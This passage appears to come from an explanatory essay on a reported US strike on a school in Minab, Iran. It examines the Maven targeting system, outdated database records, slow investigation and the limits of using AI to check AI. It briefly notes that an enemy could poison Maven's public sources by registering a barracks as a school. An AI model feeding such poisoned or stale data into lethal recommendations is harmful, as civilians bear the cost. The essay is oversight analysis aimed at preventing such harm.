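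AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that on 17 September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime. In *UN Report*, written for the advocacy site Antiwar.com, Anzalone (2026) says the mission rejected the idea that missiles meant for the base had hit the building by accident, and concluded that the United States had targeted it intentionally. But the passage he quotes names the crime as "launching an indiscriminate attack". Forces can aim at a building without knowing that it is a school, so the finding of intentional targeting is compatible with a stale record. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, the lawyer Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

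Bloomberg reported in September that an unreleased Pentagon review also cited over-reliance on AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Even if he was right, that would not establish human control, since witnesses had told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure it, as Oliverio reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) listed the reported causes as outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

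More than one of these causes could have contributed. If Maven took the building's status from the target database, its recommendation repeated the old entry, and an officer who treated that recommendation as confirmation would have mistaken one record for two independent sources. It is not publicly known whether any officer did this.

### Which duties would have caught it

| Duty | Would it have caught the error? | What is unknown |
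|---|---|---|
| Train on known failures | Possibly, if reviewers had learned to ask how old a record was | What training they had |
| Set reviewer numbers | Only if they used the extra time to look outside the database | How many people reviewed the target, and for how long |
| Log decisions | Not beforehand, since one bad approval leaves no pattern | What the approving officer saw |
| Watch for drift | Yes, if someone was checking records for age as well as checking the software | Whether anyone was |
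| Retest after updates | Probably not, unless the test included buildings that had changed use | Which version was running, and how testers had examined it |
| Rehearse the fallback | No. Manual work from the same database would repeat the error | – |
| Suspend | Yes, if the reported warnings had stopped strikes that relied on old records | Who received the warnings and who could have acted |
| Investigate | Possibly, if earlier cases of old data had led to repairs | What commanders did about those cases |

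The people in charge had reason to check for outdated data. Some target records for Syria in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had criticised the database system in 2020. American doctrine also includes target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but nobody has said publicly whether Central Command used it for this target.

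An independent check would have had the best chance of catching the error. Albergotti cites a Reuters finding that even a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school. A five-minute search for each of the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours would have taken about 83 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for ten people. The military had held the list for years, so it had plenty of time to check this building, even though automated recommendations can make a staff feel short of time.

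The investigation was slow to help anyone. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck, yet more than 120 days later there was no final public account. CNN's sources said investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and that only a few officers could see what service members had told the investigators, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it. By early July nobody had ordered the wider intelligence review that almost always follows a notable strike. One source said it could not run alongside the independent inquiry. Even so, investigators can warn other units within days that a certain kind of record is unreliable, and determine blame later.

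Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that no one checks an answer afterwards, whether it came from a person or a machine. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so suppliers don't build them.

### Using more AI to check AI

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. The military has also added more public information to the process and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that wrong data could cause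 deadly errors.

Their concern is reasonable, because an AI check may make the same error it is meant to catch. A list might contain 20 wrong targets, ten because software misread an image and ten because the database is out of date. A second program that reads the same database might catch nine of the misread images and none of the old records. Its makers could truthfully report that it had removed nearly half the errors, but a third program relying on that database could remove at most one more.

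Public maps and business listings are more useful because they come from outside the military's records. But an enemy who knows that Maven uses them could register a barracks as a school, and many real schools are not on any map. A conflict between sources should therefore pause the strike until a person has investigated, and should not automatically remove the target.

Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. That is a sensible restriction on software, but an entry could stay uncorrected despite a warning in Maven, as it did after the analyst's note in 2019, unless a named person must pass on each warning and confirm that the entry has changed.
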